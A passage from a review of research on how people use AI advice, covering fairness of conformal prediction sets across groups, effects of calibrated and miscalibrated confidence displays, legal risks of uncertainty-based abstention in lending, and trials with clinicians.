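| Task | Gap in set size, one threshold | Gap in set size, equal coverage | Inequality of benefit, one threshold | Inequality of benefit, equal coverage |
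|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Recordings | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage made the benefits of prediction sets less equal in all three tasks. When a model is less accurate for one group, raising that group's coverage means adding classes to its sets, while the other group's sets can shrink. People answer better with small sets, so the group for which the model was already more accurate benefits more. For photographs of older people, the odds ratio fell from 1.08 with one threshold to 0.91 with equal coverage, which suggests that the sets did harm, although neither figure was statistically significant.

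Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising average set size across groups, or how often a set contains a single class. But set size does not explain every result. In the biography task, the sets built for a chosen average size differed in average size by only 0.01 between women and men, yet the inequality of benefit was 1.34, slightly higher than with equal coverage.

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to five methods and a fourth task, with language models in place of people. In all four tasks, outcomes tended to be fairer with methods that had more equal set sizes and less fair with methods that had more equal coverage. Liu and colleagues recommend grouping classes of similar difficulty and giving each cluster its own threshold, the same for everyone. Of two methods, the same one was less fair with language models as with people, but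 the size of the difference was not the same. With equal coverage, the inequality on recordings was 1.28 for people and 1.79 for the language model, and on biographies it was 1.33 for people and 1.08 for the model. The trends also rest on only five methods per task, so they are better used to choose what to test on people than to replace those tests.

Equal set sizes have a drawback when one group's cases are inherently harder. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses. In group A the likelier one is right 90% of the time, and in group B each is right half the time. For 90% coverage in both groups, sets need to contain one diagnosis in group A and an average of 1.8 in group B. If the groups are the same size, equal set sizes with 90% coverage overall require an average of 1.67 diagnoses. Coverage is then 97% in group A and 83% in group B. Two thirds of patients in each group get a set with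 both diagnoses, which doesn't help the doctor choose between them. With equal coverage, no one in group A and 80% of group B would get such a set. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses results from information theory to explain when such large sets may be unavoidable.

Unlike the trials by Cresswell and colleagues, the large online experiment in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included distribution shift. On easy images, people who saw prediction sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw the model's top prediction or a fixed number of top predictions. On out-of-distribution images, the sets gave some advantage, especially when they were small.

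### Do people use displayed confidence well?

Varying the calibration of the confidence that users see is the most direct test of whether recalibration helps them. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports two such experiments. Compared with well-calibrated confidence, overconfidence reduced the gain in accuracy from AI advice by 4.7 points in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second. The main cause was misuse (following wrong advice) in the first and disuse (rejecting good advice) in the second.

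These results favour calibration, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which overstating a model's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. Both findings make sense if people differ in how much they already trust advice, because exaggerated confidence may help someone who ignores good advice but would mislead someone who follows advice too readily.

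Showing people calibrated confidence can change how much they trust a model without improving their decisions. The same paper describes a 2020 study in which showing confidence helped people match their trust to the model's reliability but was not enough to improve joint decisions. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) suggests one reason. Participants who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI less when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Accuracy stays the same if the display stops as many people from following good advice as bad advice. Participants also rarely reached the right decision when both their confidence in themselves and the AI's confidence were miscalibrated.

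*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI. Displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answer, while the quality of the AI's explanation substantially affected how much it influenced them. The paper also cites a 2020 medical study in which AI help improved diagnostic accuracy more when it included confidence scores, so the effect of showing confidence may depend on the task and the user.

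Users might also learn to correct a misleading signal themselves. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment to test this, with an AI whose confidence was standard, too high, too low or reversed. Participants judged whether the AI was right, and its confidence was their only useful clue. A person who learned that "95%" meant about 80% would be correcting the confidence as a calibrator does. After a distribution shift, that person would have to learn the new meaning from feedback, which can take weeks to arrive in a clinic.

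### Disclosure and its risks

In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue that developers should measure uncertainty and communicate it to the people affected by a model. Uncertainty estimates can show developers which groups the training data cover poorly, help experts decide when to rely on a prediction, and help users decide how much to trust the model. Bhatt and colleagues treat calibration as a precondition, because miscalibrated estimates are false information.

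One objection to reporting probabilities is that many people misunderstand them. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of German and US participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the greatest risk. Words can be misunderstood even more, as when readers of a climate report took "very likely" to mean about 60%, when it was meant to convey a probability above 90%. Bhatt and colleagues recommend stating the chances of both good and bad outcomes, using the same denominator throughout, and testing the display on its intended users.

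Experts also worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), giving a numerical range generally does not reduce trust, although very wide ranges may. In one study, people trusted scientists less after reading a wide range of projected COVID-19 deaths than after reading a single number.

A more serious objection is that uncertainty can become a reason to deny service to people whom the data cover poorly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this risk in lending and criminal sentencing under UK law. When a lender withholds uncertain predictions from its staff, those applicants wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless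 the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention may fail this test because less restrictive options exist, including recalibration. The case against abstention is stronger if the unequal abstentions come from a calibration error that the lender could have corrected.

The predictions for group B in the opening example would still be wrong 30% of the time if the lender hid the uncertainty. Disclosing it at least shows where more data could help, but the lender has to act on that information. If it rejects most applicants from group B after review, it collects few new repayment records for the group, and its estimates stay uncertain. Approving some of these applicants would produce the missing records, though some would default.

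Sargeant and colleagues prefer "selective friction", which always shows the prediction but adds a yellow flag when it is uncertain, so staff keep the information and everyone goes through the same process. However, a loan officer might take the flag as a reason to reject an applicant whom the model favoured. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most lenders' overrides of a model are either no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. In the opening example, the flag would appear for every patient in group B and none in group A, so staff could come to treat it as a mark of the group.

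Warnings can also have little effect. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing if the report carried five written warnings about the tool's limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little means of evaluating the tool and tend to stay close to a score once they have seen it. They conclude that flags are easier to defend in law than abstention, but that it is still uncertain whether flags improve decisions.

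### Professionals in their own work

Most of these trials used online participants and unfamiliar tasks, and professionals can behave differently. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, when dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 10% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 86% of cases. In an earlier study, members of the public classifying paintings were more willing to follow an AI, whether it was right or wrong. A display designed to curb the public's overreliance could therefore make dermatologists ignore even more good advice.

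Trials with professionals often don't measure the quality of their decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a network had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the network's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Greater trust and faster review benefit patients only if the physicians still catch the network's mistakes.

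Experiments also simplify clinical work. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* notes that its physicians chose between two actions, while clinicians usually have more options and can consider a patient's history and other illnesses. Cresswell and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every response, which helps people learn when to trust a model but seldom happens in a clinic. Studies of actual care have other problems. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* rated both of its real-world virtual care studies at high risk of bias, partly because of commercial involvement.

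A hospital could run its own trial by showing doctors the recalibrated confidence for a random half of its patients and comparing the doctors' error rates between the two halves. It would need about 1,800 patients in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect the same rise within group B, which makes up a fifth of its patients, it would need about 9,000.
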